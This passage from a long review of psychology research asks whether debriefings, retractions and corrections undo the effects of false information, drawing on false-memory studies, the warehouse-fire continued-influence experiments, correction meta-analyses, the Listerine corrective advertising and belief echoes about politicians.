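The students may have stayed upset for reasons that the debriefing did not address. Solving only one puzzle out of 12 was embarrassing, regardless of what the puzzles measured. Miketta also cites an earlier Cyberball experiment in which being left out seemed to hurt people about as much even when they knew from the start that a computer controlled the other players. If the hurt does not depend on believing that real people are responsible, an experimenter cannot relieve it by correcting that belief.

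### What people still felt the next day

Miketta also sent participants an online questionnaire after they had gone home. Half of those in the self-esteem experiments answered within 12 to 28 hours, depending on the experiment. Threatened students answered more negatively than the others, with a pooled difference of one standard deviation (95% interval 0.58 to 1.42). In the second exclusion experiment, 52 of the 92 students replied, half of them within 11 hours. On a five-point scale of preoccupation and bad feeling about the game, excluded students averaged 2.03 and included students 1.61.

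These differences are large, but they don't show that the false feedback still affected how students saw themselves. On the questionnaires, students reported how often the feedback or the game came to mind and, in most of the self-esteem experiments, how much they had liked the study and how likeable they found the experimenter. A student could dislike an experiment or keep thinking about it the next day without believing anything false. The follow-ups also can't show how much the debriefing helped, because every student had received one.

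Another part of the dissertation suggests that distress can last without any deception. Participants watched film clips of events such as accidents or extreme violence, then discussed the experience with the experimenter. Their stress symptoms fell sharply but had not completely gone after 20 days.

### Invented news and invented childhoods

Memory researchers have had more success. *Fool Me Twice* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) followed up people who had read invented political news a week before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum. In one story, a campaign had to destroy illegal posters paid for by foreign lobbyists. In the original debriefing, the researchers said that they had made the stories up and showed each one again, preceded by the word "FALSE".

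Six months later, 630 of these people took another memory test, as did 474 new recruits who had not seen the stories. Among the debriefed participants, 14% reported remembering the poster story, down from 24% in the first study. Among the new recruits, 21% reported remembering it, so reading the story seems to have had no remaining harmful effect on the debriefed participants. But the study had no undebriefed group, so this result could reflect the debriefing, six months of forgetting, or both.

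General caution may explain much of the result. The debriefed participants were also less likely than the new recruits to "remember" a new invented story about Facebook (9% versus 16%), the same seven-point difference as for the poster story. When the researchers warned everyone that some stories might be fake, 66% of the debriefed participants and 62% of the new recruits identified the poster story as fake, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who explained how they had identified the fake stories, only 5% mentioned recognizing a story from the first study.

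This caution may also have weakened participants' memory of some real events. Of the debriefed participants, 15% reported remembering real comments by Pope Francis about the referendum, compared with 25% of the new recruits. But both groups remembered a real memorial in Dublin equally well, so the loss was not general. Researchers can apparently avoid it altogether. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Can Be Reversed* describes techniques, developed in Britain and Germany, that corrected planted memories without damaging true ones.

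One result does suggest that the debriefing removed the political bias for the particular story that the researchers had marked as false, but not for a nearly identical story about the other campaign. Some participants had originally read that the Yes campaign destroyed the posters, and others that the No campaign did. At the follow-up, 13% of people who saw the same version again "remembered" it, whether it embarrassed their own side or their opponents. Among those who saw the reverse version, 23% "remembered" it when it embarrassed their opponents and 8% when it embarrassed their own side.

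*Debriefing works* followed up 1,547 people and measured what they planned to do about their health, as well as their memories and beliefs. Misinformation had slightly changed these plans, and this change had also disappeared at the follow-up. This is weaker evidence than the fall in false memories, because an effect that starts out small is hard to detect later even if some of it survives.

*Unringing the bell* followed 123 people in a replication of "Lost in the Mall", a 1990s experiment in which researchers persuaded people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. Researchers debriefed the participants two to four weeks after planting the memory, according to Nautilus' *What Makes a Memory Real*. Afterward, belief in the event fell steeply, while false memories of it faded more slowly.

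People can stop believing that an event happened and still remember it, which psychologists call a *nonbelieved memory*. This is possible because people don't judge whether something happened only by how vividly they can picture it, and according to Nautilus, a debriefing alone does not make a memory less vivid. In an experiment that Greenspan and Loftus describe, researchers persuaded some participants that they had taken a hot-air balloon ride as children. After the debriefing, over half of those with a false memory gave it up, and another 38% stopped believing in the ride but kept some memory of it. Only one person still both believed in the ride and remembered it. One participant accepted his father's word that there had been no ride but added, "But I really still have images of the balloon."

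This debriefing corrected almost everyone's beliefs about what had happened, but more than a third of those with a false memory did not return to their earlier state of mind. Children may be harder to correct in both respects. Greenspan and Loftus cite a study in which, after a debriefing, nearly 40% of elementary-school children still strongly endorsed false memories of choking on candy or being abducted by a UFO.

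### Naming the false detail

Greenspan and Loftus wanted to know how people with corrected memories would answer a direct question. Their second experiment, with 439 students, compared an enhanced debriefing with an ordinary one and with none. Students given the enhanced debriefing read how memory errors arise, how they lead eyewitnesses to identify the wrong person, and that such errors are normal. They were also told about one of the two false details in their test, that the thief had stolen a camera (he had stolen a wallet), but not about the other, the red jacket.

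The students retook the test about a week later. Among misled students who had answered "camera" the first time, 76% gave the same answer without a debriefing, 65% after the ordinary one, and 18% after the enhanced one. Among misled students who had not answered "camera" at first, 10% chose it after the enhanced debriefing, so 18% is not far above the background rate. For the jacket, 74% of those who had first answered "red" repeated that answer after the enhanced debriefing, about the same as in the other two groups.

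This experiment also had control students who never received the misinformation. Greenspan and Loftus measured how strongly being misled was associated with answering "camera" at the retest, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. The association was 0.38 without a debriefing, 0.31 after the ordinary one and 0.04 after the enhanced one. For the jacket, it was 0.19 without a debriefing and 0.17 after either kind.

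The same students read the same explanation of memory errors for both details, but it had no measurable effect on the detail that the debriefing left out. This suggests that a process debriefing may not help people who don't know which of their beliefs to correct. In the suicide-note experiment, participants knew which belief was in question.

Naming a false detail may not be enough either. Greenspan and Loftus note that it has not always helped in earlier research, and they tested it only in debriefings that included the added explanation. They named only the stolen item, never the jacket, so some of the difference in results may come from the items themselves. Because the test offered three answers, a student who remembered from the debriefing that "camera" was wrong could reject it without remembering the video any better.

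### Comparing beliefs with moods

The firefighter debriefing may have left much of the belief in place because it discredited the evidence without contradicting the belief. Miketta's debriefings had the same limitation. She did not know whether her participants were intelligent or likeable, so she could tell them only that the test and the ratings provided no evidence either way. But Murphy and colleagues could tell their participants that no campaign had destroyed any posters.

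McFarland and colleagues' success does not fit this pattern neatly, since they did not tell participants their true ability either. Their participants had probably never wondered whether they could recognize a suicide note, and may have had little reason to keep thinking about it once they learned the test was worthless. A student who has just failed a supposed intelligence test can easily recall other failures that seem to confirm the result, and the debriefing does not address those. This is only a possible explanation, because the researchers did not measure what students recalled.

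The outcomes also differ in ways that favor the memory researchers. Participants who remember the debriefing can correctly answer "Did this happen?", whereas "How do you feel?" has no correct answer. Moods may also need time to recover after their cause has gone, and Miketta measured them within minutes, whereas the memory researchers often waited days or months. It would be fairer to compare the memory results with whether Miketta's participants believed, after debriefing, that two strangers had really rated them badly. They had all ticked a box saying they understood this was untrue, so by the standard of the memory experiments her debriefing worked. Conversely, Murphy and colleagues did not report whether participants thought less of the campaign that the poster story had blamed.

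The difference in outcomes does not explain everything. For the measure Miketta called self-perception, students rated how intelligent, capable or talented they were compared with the average student, and these ratings express beliefs. After the failed test, the gap on this measure was 0.56 points on a seven-point scale without a debriefing and 0.61 with one.

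## Does retracting a false report stop people relying on it?

Debriefed participants hear the truth from the person who deceived them. Outside the laboratory, people usually have weaker evidence that a report was false. When the police revise a statement or a newspaper withdraws a story, readers have to decide how far to trust the new version over the old one. Psychologists study this with stories in which a later report retracts an earlier one. They call readers' continued reliance on the retracted report the *continued-influence effect*.

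### The warehouse fire

Much of this research uses the same story about a fire at a stationery warehouse, from a 1988 experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Johnson and Seifert reported two experiments with the story in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), and their 1994 article made the method standard.

Students at the University of Michigan read a booklet of short messages about a fire in a storage hall, in the order they supposedly arrived. At 4:00 a.m. the fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet's wiring started the fire. At 4:30 a police investigator named Lucas passes on reports that cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders had been in the closet. Later messages describe thick, oily smoke, several explosions, and toxic fumes that sent two firefighters to the hospital. At 10:40 Lucas sends a second message saying that the closet had been empty before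 the fire. Another message lists the hall's contents, including paper, envelopes and photocopiers.

The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Some questions were about facts in the messages, and others called for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who didn't know which booklet a student had read counted the answers that fit the idea of carelessly stored paint and gas. References to carelessness counted too, so a student could score above zero without having read about paint.

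In the first experiment, with 61 students, those whose booklet never retracted the report gave 3.88 such answers on average. Those who read the retraction gave 3.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third group gave 1.13 after reading that the closet was empty and that a store across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. With the third group as the control, the share retained is (3.40 − 1.13)/(3.88 − 1.13), or about 83%.

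Of the students who read the retraction, 80% recalled it. When the experimenters asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of the whole sample blamed the paint and gas. The others named causes such as faulty wiring or arson, or left the question blank. The effect is therefore narrower than a persistent belief in the report, since students used the paint to explain fumes and explosions even when they would not have said it caused the fire.

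In the second experiment, 81 students read one of four booklets. Two of the booklets added that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which suggested arson.

| What the booklet said | Inferences fitting paint and gas | Inferences fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
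| Paint and gas, then a retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Closet empty throughout, evidence of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The retraction alone again changed almost nothing. Students who also read about the rags and drums explained the fire much the same way as students who had never read about paint. But they still mentioned paint or gas about as often as students who had read no retraction. Some mentions came from the written summaries, where a student might only have been retelling the story, so the mentions are weaker evidence of reliance than the inferences.

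Johnson and Seifert concluded that a retraction works better when it comes with another cause for the fire. But gasoline-soaked rags are good evidence of arson whether or not the closet held paint, so the rags alone might have made students less likely to blame the paint. Their design can't rule out this simpler explanation, because no group read about both paint and arson without a retraction.

### The 2023 replication

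*I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the 1994 version of the experiment online in French translation. Of 44 people, 21 read the report about paint and gas and then its retraction. The other 23 read that the closet was empty, with no mention of paint or gas. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers according to how plausible each was, instead of writing their own. One of the four answers to each question fitted the false report.

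People who had read the report and its retraction gave those answers an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, and the control group gave them 15.8. Someone who found all the answers equally plausible would have given them 15. The two groups differed by 0.69 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.29), compared with 1.52 in the original experiment.

This supports the existence of the effect but is weak evidence of its size. A sample of 44 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.87 standard deviations, not the 0.397 that Laurent and colleagues state, and small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects. They also had no group that read the report without a retraction, so we don't know what share of the report's effect remained after it was retracted.

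The replication used a different kind of control group from an earlier attempt that Laurent and colleagues describe. In that 2019 study, Connor Desai and Reimers used the same story, but their control group read the denial without the report. These people learned that "a closet reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty, and they mentioned the materials as often as people who had read both messages.

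Laurent and colleagues point out that this could mean the retraction had worked, since reading the report made no difference. Connor Desai and Reimers thought the denial itself had made the control group think of paint and gas, which is the same idea as Wegner and colleagues' transparent denials. This explanation also fits the replication, where the control group read no such denial and gave the paint fewer points. But the 2019 experimenters also made everyone spend at least ten seconds on each message, which may have helped people absorb the retraction.

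Most of Johnson and Seifert's students remembered what the store across the street sold, yet they rarely used it to explain the fire. If a denial can suggest paint as a cause when the store did not, that may be because the denial mentions paint in the closet where the fire began, while readers have no reason to connect the store's paint with the warehouse.

### Why people keep using the report

Johnson and Seifert's explanation is that people who follow a story build a *mental model* of it, a picture of what happened and why. Paint and gas explain the oily smoke, the explosions and the fumes. The retraction removes this explanation without replacing it, so readers who then have to explain the fumes go back to the paint and gas because they have no other good explanation.

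This resembles Anderson and colleagues' account of the firefighter experiments, but the participants there had formed their explanations before the debriefing. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) tested whether readers keep relying on a false report only if they have had time to draw conclusions from it before the retraction. Some of their 64 students read the retraction straight after the report, before the smoke and explosions were mentioned. Others read it several messages later. Both groups drew about the same number of conclusions from the paint and gas, though with only about 20 students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the students who read the immediate retraction must have drawn most of these conclusions after learning that the report was false, so a failure to revise earlier conclusions can't fully explain why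 they relied on it.

Another possibility is that the report and the retraction both stay in memory, but people fail to think of the retraction when they need it. On this account, a question about toxic fumes brings paint to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort. The memory experiments described earlier support part of this account, since corrected beliefs drifted back as people forgot the corrections.

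In the warehouse experiments, however, hardly anybody had forgotten the retraction. In Johnson and Seifert's second experiment, 95% of the students who read only a retraction recalled it, yet they used the paint in their answers as much as anyone. This is evidence against forgetting as the explanation, but less clearly against a lapse in retrieval, because the questionnaire asked directly about corrections at the end. A student could answer that question correctly after failing to think of the retraction ten questions earlier.

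*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people relied less on a retracted report, but still relied on it somewhat, if the experimenters had explained the continued-influence effect to them at the outset. People who expect to be misled may take more trouble to check whether a remembered fact still stands, which would help if they rely on retracted reports because they fail to check.

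### Refusing the retraction

Readers may also remember a retraction but not believe it. O'Rear and Radvansky argued in 2020 that this disbelief contributes to continued reliance on the false report. People who believe a retraction rely less on the original report, but researchers have still found substantial reliance after retractions that participants rated as highly credible.

Refusing to accept a retraction can be sensible. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers say only what is relevant and what they have good reason to believe. A speaker who asserts something and then denies it appears to break these rules, so the listener may try to make sense of both statements, for instance by supposing that somebody moved the paint. Bush, Johnson and Seifert predicted in *The Implications of Corrections* (1994) that a retraction would work better if it explained how the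 mistake happened. They tested four retractions on 116 students and, unusually for this research, included both comparison groups needed to calculate the share retained.

| Investigator's second message | Inferences fitting paint and gas | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| No retraction | 4.05 | |
| The closet was empty | 2.16 | 44% |
| The closet was empty, and clear evidence shows that nobody ever stored paint or gas on the premises | 3.16 | 73% |
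| The closet held cans of coffee and soda instead | 1.85 | 34% |
| A delivery of paint and gas never arrived because of a truckers' strike | 1.74 | 31% |
| Control (never read about paint or gas) | 0.70 | |

The results followed the order Bush and colleagues predicted. The two retractions that included an explanation worked best, and the more emphatic denial worked worst, perhaps because readers wondered why the police were insisting.

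The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The explained retractions did better than the other two combined, mainly because the emphatic denial did so badly. Their advantage over the plain retraction is less than 0.4 of an inference, with a standard error of about 0.5, estimated from the variation that Bush and colleagues report. The difference between the plain and the emphatic retraction was not significant either. A later experiment on explained retractions, described above, found that attributing a false report to an error or to a lie made little difference. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which the way a correction arranged its material also made little difference.

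The plain retraction also removed more than half of the effect here, although it removed almost none in the 1993 experiments, which used the same story and took place at the same university. With around 20 students per group, these percentages could differ a good deal by chance.

Bush and colleagues noticed that some students wrote that paint could have caused the fumes "if there was paint", or that paint had come off the walls. The coder counted these answers as reliance, though they don't contradict the retraction. Without them, the share retained falls from 44% to 35% after the plain retraction, and from about a third to about a fifth after the retractions with an explanation. So part of the continued-influence effect in this experiment comes from people who had accepted the retraction and were still trying to answer the question.

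*To be continued* (2025) reports six experiments with 1,446 participants, who often used a retracted report even though they recognized it as misleading. Those who did this relied on the report more than other participants did, and said they used it because it was relevant and explained things. The paper proposes that people choose between a report and its retraction partly by how much uncertainty each would leave, and prefer the report because it gives them a complete story for little effort.

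After the experimenters debriefed everyone, reliance on the report fell most among the participants who had identified it as misleading. If these participants had been unable to stop using the report, the debriefing shouldn't have helped them more than the others. They had been asked "What could have caused the toxic fumes?", which allows for merely possible causes, so it seems more likely that they were trying to give the best available explanation of the story and that the debriefing changed what they thought the experimenters wanted.

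The three mechanisms don't exclude each other, and most of these experiments can't separate them. A gap in the story gives people a reason to return to the report, but whether they do may depend on whether they think of the retraction and believe it. The evidence is weakest for simple forgetting, at least within an hour of reading. It is better for the idea that people want an explanation, although the experiment that best supports this idea lacks the group needed to rule out the influence of the arson evidence.

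The evidence also comes largely from one story, and the effect has not appeared in every story researchers have tried. The questions concern how readers explain an event, not how they feel about the people involved, and a retraction may affect those feelings differently.

### What the meta-analyses pooled

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments into an average. *Debunking* (2017), by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, combined 52 sets of results from 6,878 people. It gives averages for three comparisons, in standard deviations:

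- Misinformation moved people by 2.41 to 3.08, compared with people who never received it.
- Corrections moved people back by 1.14 to 1.33.
- After the correction, people were still 0.75 to 1.06 away from those who never received the misinformation.

These effects are very large, as expected when experimenters measure belief in something they have just told people about a fictional event. Dividing the third result by the first suggests that 24% to 44% of the effect remained after correction, but subtracting the second from the first suggests that 45% to 63% did. The two calculations would agree if all three averages came from the same experiments. Because they disagree, neither range is very reliable, and the safest reading is that corrections removed a large part of the effect but still left much of it in place.

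In the 2017 meta-analysis, corrections were less effective when people had come up with reasons supporting the misinformation, which fits the second firefighter experiment. Detailed corrections were more effective. Co-author Kathleen Hall Jamieson said in a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center that simply calling something false, or explaining briefly, is "largely ineffective".

However, experiments with more detailed corrections also found more misinformation remaining afterwards. A long correction might remind people of the false claim. Or researchers may have written longer corrections for more powerful misinformation, which had a larger effect to begin with, so more could remain even after a correction removed more. The meta-analysis compared different experiments, so it can't show which explanation is right.

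In 2023 Chan and Albarracín published a second meta-analysis, limited to claims about science, such as those concerning vaccines or climate change. They concluded that attempts to correct such claims were, on average, not successful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, give the figures behind this: 75 studies, 245 effects, and an average of 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.26. (The average first published was 0.19, before Chan and Albarracín corrected some coding errors.)

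Butler and colleagues objected that the average mixed two different things. Take $C$, $U$ and $D$ again for the averages of the control, uncorrected and corrected groups. Some of the effects in the meta-analysis measured what the correction achieved, $U - D$. Others measured what it failed to achieve, $D - C$, and Chan and Albarracín gave these a minus sign before averaging. With one effect of each kind, the result is

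$$\frac{(U-D)-(D-C)}{2}=\frac{U+C}{2}-D$$

This is zero when $D$ lies halfway between $C$ and $U$. An average of zero therefore means that the corrections removed half of the effect, but a reader would naturally think they removed none. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares it to a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

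Simmons used the same data to separate the two kinds of effect. Corrections moved beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations in the right direction, and 0.39 standard deviations of the misinformation's effect remained. If the two figures came from comparable experiments, the share of the misinformation's effect that remained would be 0.39/(0.39 + 0.48), or about 45%. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages because the studies behind them differ so much.

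Chan and Albarracín (2025) reply that they never claimed corrections had no effect. They estimate the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.50), using a different statistical model from Simmons's. They had pooled the two kinds because only 28% of the experiments measured both, and because they mainly wanted to know what made corrections more or less successful. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reran the original code on the original data in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and confirmed the main results, so the dispute is over what the average means.

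Chan and Albarracín's other reason for pooling the two kinds of experiment is that both show signs of publication bias. Unusually few small experiments on corrections found a weak effect, and unusually few small experiments on persistence found that little of the misinformation's effect remained. Researchers who study corrections may be leaving their failures unpublished, while those who study persistence may be leaving out cases in which beliefs returned to normal. If so, the average effect in each group is too high. Pooling them partly cancels the two biases, but the resulting number is hard to interpret.

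The 2023 estimate of the effect of corrections was much smaller than the 2017 estimate (0.39 against at least 1.14). One likely reason is that people already have beliefs about topics like vaccines, but not about an invented warehouse. Corrections on science worked better when they were detailed and when people already knew something about the topic, and worse when the topic was politically polarized. APA's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement, also concludes that corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and that they work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. A correction's tone and its position on a social media page seem to matter less.

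### When keeping some of the belief is reasonable

Most of these researchers treat any reliance on a retracted report as a mistake. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) disagree in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*. They argue that a retraction is one more statement from a source that could be wrong, so someone who isn't certain the retraction is true has a reason to keep part of the belief.

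Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a closet contained paint. She reads a report that it did, and her probability rises to 0.8. Then she reads a retraction, and she is 90% confident that the retraction is right. If it is right, the report was worthless and she should go back to 0.2. If it is wrong, the report stands and she should stay at 0.8. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

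$$0.1\times 0.8+0.9\times 0.2=0.26$$

The report raised her probability by 0.6, and 0.06 of that remains, so she retains 10% of the effect. If her confidence in the retraction is $r$, it is reasonable for her to retain a share $1-r$ of the effect. At 60% confidence, her probability would be 0.44 and she would retain 40% of the effect. That 40% is close to the 44% that remained after Bush and colleagues' plain retraction, but the comparison is loose because their figure is based on a count of answers, not a probability.

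Readers would need a reason to doubt a retraction this much. Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, point to how reliable the two sources are and whether one depends on the other. In the warehouse story, both messages come from Investigator Lucas, so a reader who learns that his 4:30 message was wrong might well doubt the one he sends at 10:40. Sources can also be connected in ways that make a retraction less informative. For example, if a newspaper withdraws a story under threat of a lawsuit, its readers have little reason to think the story is false.

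The example assumes that a correct retraction only cancels the report and gives no other information about the claim, but many retractions give more. If Lucas's second message states that the closet was empty, and this is correct, the probability of paint in the closet is zero, not 0.2. The calculation becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.08, which is below the reader's initial 0.2. Relying on the paint after the retraction is therefore harder to justify than the first calculation suggests. A defender could reply that the oily smoke and explosions are independent evidence of something flammable, and that the false report only drew the reader's attention to it. Anderson and colleagues allowed for this exception in belief perseverance.

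Readers do not seem to do these calculations. Desai and colleagues found that many participants accepted the assumptions that make it rational to keep relying on a retracted report, but very few could revise their beliefs in full as the model requires. People may instead use a shortcut that leads to a defensible answer in some cases but not in others.

The defense is much weaker when the speaker admits having invented the report. An honestly mistaken speaker may have had some evidence for the report and may be wrong to retract it, but a speaker who invented it had no evidence and knows that better than anyone. The listener therefore has little reason to be only 60% confident in the admission unless she suspects a motive for a false confession. If she were 99% confident, her probability would be 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.206, and 1% of the report's effect would remain.

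Doubting the admission doesn't justify relying on the report either. If the speaker is lying about having lied, he is still a liar, so his report never justified a probability of 0.8. Suppose it justified only 0.5. Then even a listener who was just 90% sure of the admission should end at 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23, keeping 5% of the original effect.

On one measure in the first firefighter experiment, participants kept more than half of the effect after debriefing. By this model, that would be justified only if they thought the experimenters' admission was more likely false than true. The participants whom Anderson and colleagues interviewed had no such suspicion.

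### Listerine's correction

For decades, Warner-Lambert told consumers that its mouthwash Listerine helped prevent colds and sore throats. In 1975 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found the claim false. The FTC thought that stopping the claim would not be enough, because people would go on believing it after the advertisements ended. It ordered the company to state in future Listerine advertising that the product "will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity", until the company had spent about $10 million on Listerine advertising.

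In *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), a federal appeals court upheld most of the FTC's order but struck the opening words of the disclosure, "Contrary to prior advertising". The court thought those words might suit a case of deliberate deception but would mainly humiliate the company here. The FTC had wanted them to catch people's attention. They would also have told people where their belief came from, whereas the remaining text only denied the claim.

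The corrected advertisements ran for 16 months between 1978 and 1980. In television commercials, the correction lasted about five of the thirty seconds. Armstrong, Gurol and Russ (1983) surveyed national samples by telephone at several points during the campaign. Belief that Listerine worked against colds fell significantly but remained common. In surveys from the period, 42% of Listerine users thought the company was still advertising it as a cold remedy. Some 57% said its supposed medicinal effects were a key reason for buying it, compared with 15% of users of a competing brand.

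We can't calculate a share retained from these figures. The advertisements reached the whole country, so no group saw the old claim without the correction, and hardly anyone had never met the claim. People who believed in the cold remedy were also more likely to use Listerine, which would explain some of the gap between the brands even if the correction had worked well on everyone else. But the 42% suggests that many users had never taken in the correction. Nearly everyone in the warehouse experiments could recall the retraction because they had read it in a booklet minutes earlier, whereas viewers had five seconds to notice the correction in the middle of a commercial for the product.

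## Do feelings outlast the claim that caused them?

Readers in the warehouse studies had to explain a fire, so their answers couldn't show whether someone who accepted that the closet was empty still thought badly of the company that owned the warehouse. That could easily happen, because a false report can change an attitude in more than one way. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that a mayor took a bribe, and her average rating falls from 60 to 40 out of 100. She loses 8 of the 20 points because readers dislike the bribe itself, and the other 12 because they conclude that she is greedy. If the newspaper withdraws the story and every reader believes the withdrawal, but nobody reconsiders whether she is greedy, her rating rises only to 48. Readers no longer believe she took the bribe, but 60% of the drop in her rating remains.

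To detect whether a feeling outlasts the claim that caused it, an experimenter has to measure both the belief and the attitude in the same three groups, and check that the false report changed the attitude. Coppock and several co-authors (2023) ran eight experiments with actual misinformation from the 2020 US election. Fact-checks lowered false beliefs by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale but had very little effect on attitudes toward politicians. The misinformation had also had very little effect on those attitudes, so the fact-checks had almost nothing to undo, and the results are not evidence of a lasting dislike.

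### Heartbeats and Chinese characters

In an early experiment, published in 1966 by the psychologist Stuart Valins, male students looked at ten slides of semi-nude women while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The sounds were fake, and their rate changed for only half of the slides. Students found the women on those slides more attractive. In a 1974 chapter on the ineffectiveness of debriefing, Valins reported that such preferences persisted after students learned that the heartbeats were not theirs.

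Valins suggested that a student who thought he heard his heart react to a photograph of a woman looked for a reason and found something attractive in it, perhaps her smile. Learning in a debriefing that the sound was fake would not change what he had found, because the smile really is in the photograph.

Sherman and Kim (2002), in *Affective Perseverance*, used material that gave people fewer reasons of their own for their preferences. Students who knew no Chinese learned English meanings for 20 Chinese characters. Half the meanings were pleasant words such as "peace", and half were unpleasant ones such as "disease". The students then saw the characters in pairs, one pleasant and one unpleasant, and chose the one they preferred. After a short break, the researchers used a computer to tell them that these meanings were wrong and teach them the "real" ones, which in most of the studies were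 neutral words such as "calendar". The students then chose again.

Sherman and Kim used two versions of the materials so that the pleasant words were not always paired with the prettier characters. Students with no remaining preference should therefore have chosen the formerly pleasant character about 50% of the time, so the last column uses 50% as the control value.

| Study | New meanings | Chose the pleasant character before correction | Chose it after correction | Share retained |
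|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (19 students) | Neutral | 73.7% | 59.6% | 41% |
| 2 (22 students) | Neutral | Not asked | 57.5% | |
| 3 (19 students) | Neutral, confirmed by a reference book | 70.0% | 59.5% | 48% |
| 4 (18 students) | Opposite in feeling | 63.4% | 35.6% | Below zero |

Study 2 left out the first round of choices, so students could not have been repeating earlier answers to seem consistent. In Study 3, students could look up the characters in a published guide to Chinese. Afterwards they chose a synonym of the true meaning 84% of the time, a synonym of the false meaning 10% of the time, and the opposite of the false meaning 6% of the time. Sherman and Kim then looked only at pairs in which a student had identified both true meanings. Students still preferred the formerly pleasant character in 62% of these pairs, so failure to learn the corrections does not explain the preference.

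Sherman and Kim conclude that feelings are relatively impervious to this kind of correction. But more than half of the preference disappeared in both studies that measured it twice, which suggests that feelings are less resistant than this conclusion implies. No group chose again without a correction, so some of that decline might have happened anyway.

It is also unclear whether the feeling survived independently of the claim, since students could still recall 54.5% of the false meanings at the end of Study 1. Someone who sees a character and thinks of "peace" may like it for that reason, even though she knows the translation is wrong. This would be another case of the transparent denials that Wegner and colleagues described.

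In Study 4, characters that had first meant something pleasant now meant something unpleasant, and the reverse. Students preferred the newly pleasant characters 64.4% of the time, about as strongly as they had preferred the originally pleasant ones, so the new meanings clearly outweighed the old. Sherman and Kim infer that none of the original feeling remained. But if 40% of it had remained and worked against an equally strong new feeling, the figure would have been about 58%. The standard error was 5 points, so the study can't rule that out.

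### Politicians after a correction

*Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) is named for effects on attitudes that remain after a false claim has been discredited. *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018) describes one of Thorson's three experiments. Some participants read a news article containing a false claim about a candidate, followed by a correction. Others read the article without the correction, and a control group read neither the claim nor the correction. The correction eliminated belief in the claim, but people who read it still rated the candidate lower than the control group did. Thorson found belief echoes even when the correction came immediately.

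Thorson's dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), distinguishes two ways this can happen. In an *affective* echo, the accusation influences people's evaluations more than the correction does, largely without their noticing. In a *cognitive* echo, people accept that the accusation is false but reason that someone who attracts such accusations is more likely to have done something else wrong.

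That reasoning can be sound. Suppose 30% of politicians are corrupt, and corrupt politicians attract false accusations twice as often as honest ones, perhaps because they make more enemies. The probability that a falsely accused politician is corrupt is then

$$\frac{0.3\times 2}{0.3\times 2+0.7\times 1}=\frac{0.6}{1.3}\approx 46\%$$

If corrupt politicians attract false accusations more often than honest ones do, a voter who knows this should think worse of an accused politician even if she is certain that the accusation is false. If both groups attracted false accusations equally often, the probability that the politician is corrupt would stay at 30%.

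The dissertation reports that affective echoes occurred across party lines, while cognitive ones were more likely when the false claim fitted a person's political views. Later researchers summarize the 2016 results differently. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) say in *Did he or didn't he?* that the effect appeared only for politicians from the opposing party. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) say in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* that it may disappear only when people deliberate first and the candidate belongs to their own party.

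*Beliefs Don't Always Persevere* (Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler, 2013) describes two experiments from 2007 in which feelings about a politician outlasted the claim that caused them. John Bullock told participants that an invented Republican Senate candidate held unpopular positions on education and the environment, then told them he had made this up. The false information still made participants, especially Democrats, disapprove of the candidate more. Michael Cobb's participants read that an invented politician seemed to have broken campaign finance law, and then that somebody else's accounting error had created the false impression. They agreed that he was completely innocent but rated him lower than a control group did.

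Cohen and colleagues used 27 fictional candidates to test whether the effect lasts. American participants read a short biography of each candidate and then two mock social media posts. For a third of the candidates, the posts were an accusation of something like bribery or sexual harassment and a refutation that explained how the false story had arisen. For another third, the accusation went unanswered, and for the rest, both posts were harmless. Every participant saw all three kinds of candidate, and the researchers varied which candidates received which posts.

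Participants rated candidates who had faced a refuted accusation lower than candidates who had never been accused. The difference was 0.56 standard deviations among 437 people in the first experiment and 0.50 among 517 people in the second. Half an hour later, it was about 0.27 in both experiments. In the second experiment, 402 people returned after two days, and the difference among them was also 0.27. The standard deviations here measure how much the difference varied from person to person, so these figures are not comparable with effect sizes from experiments on separate groups. Participants were also less likely to choose the falsely accused candidate in a hypothetical election.

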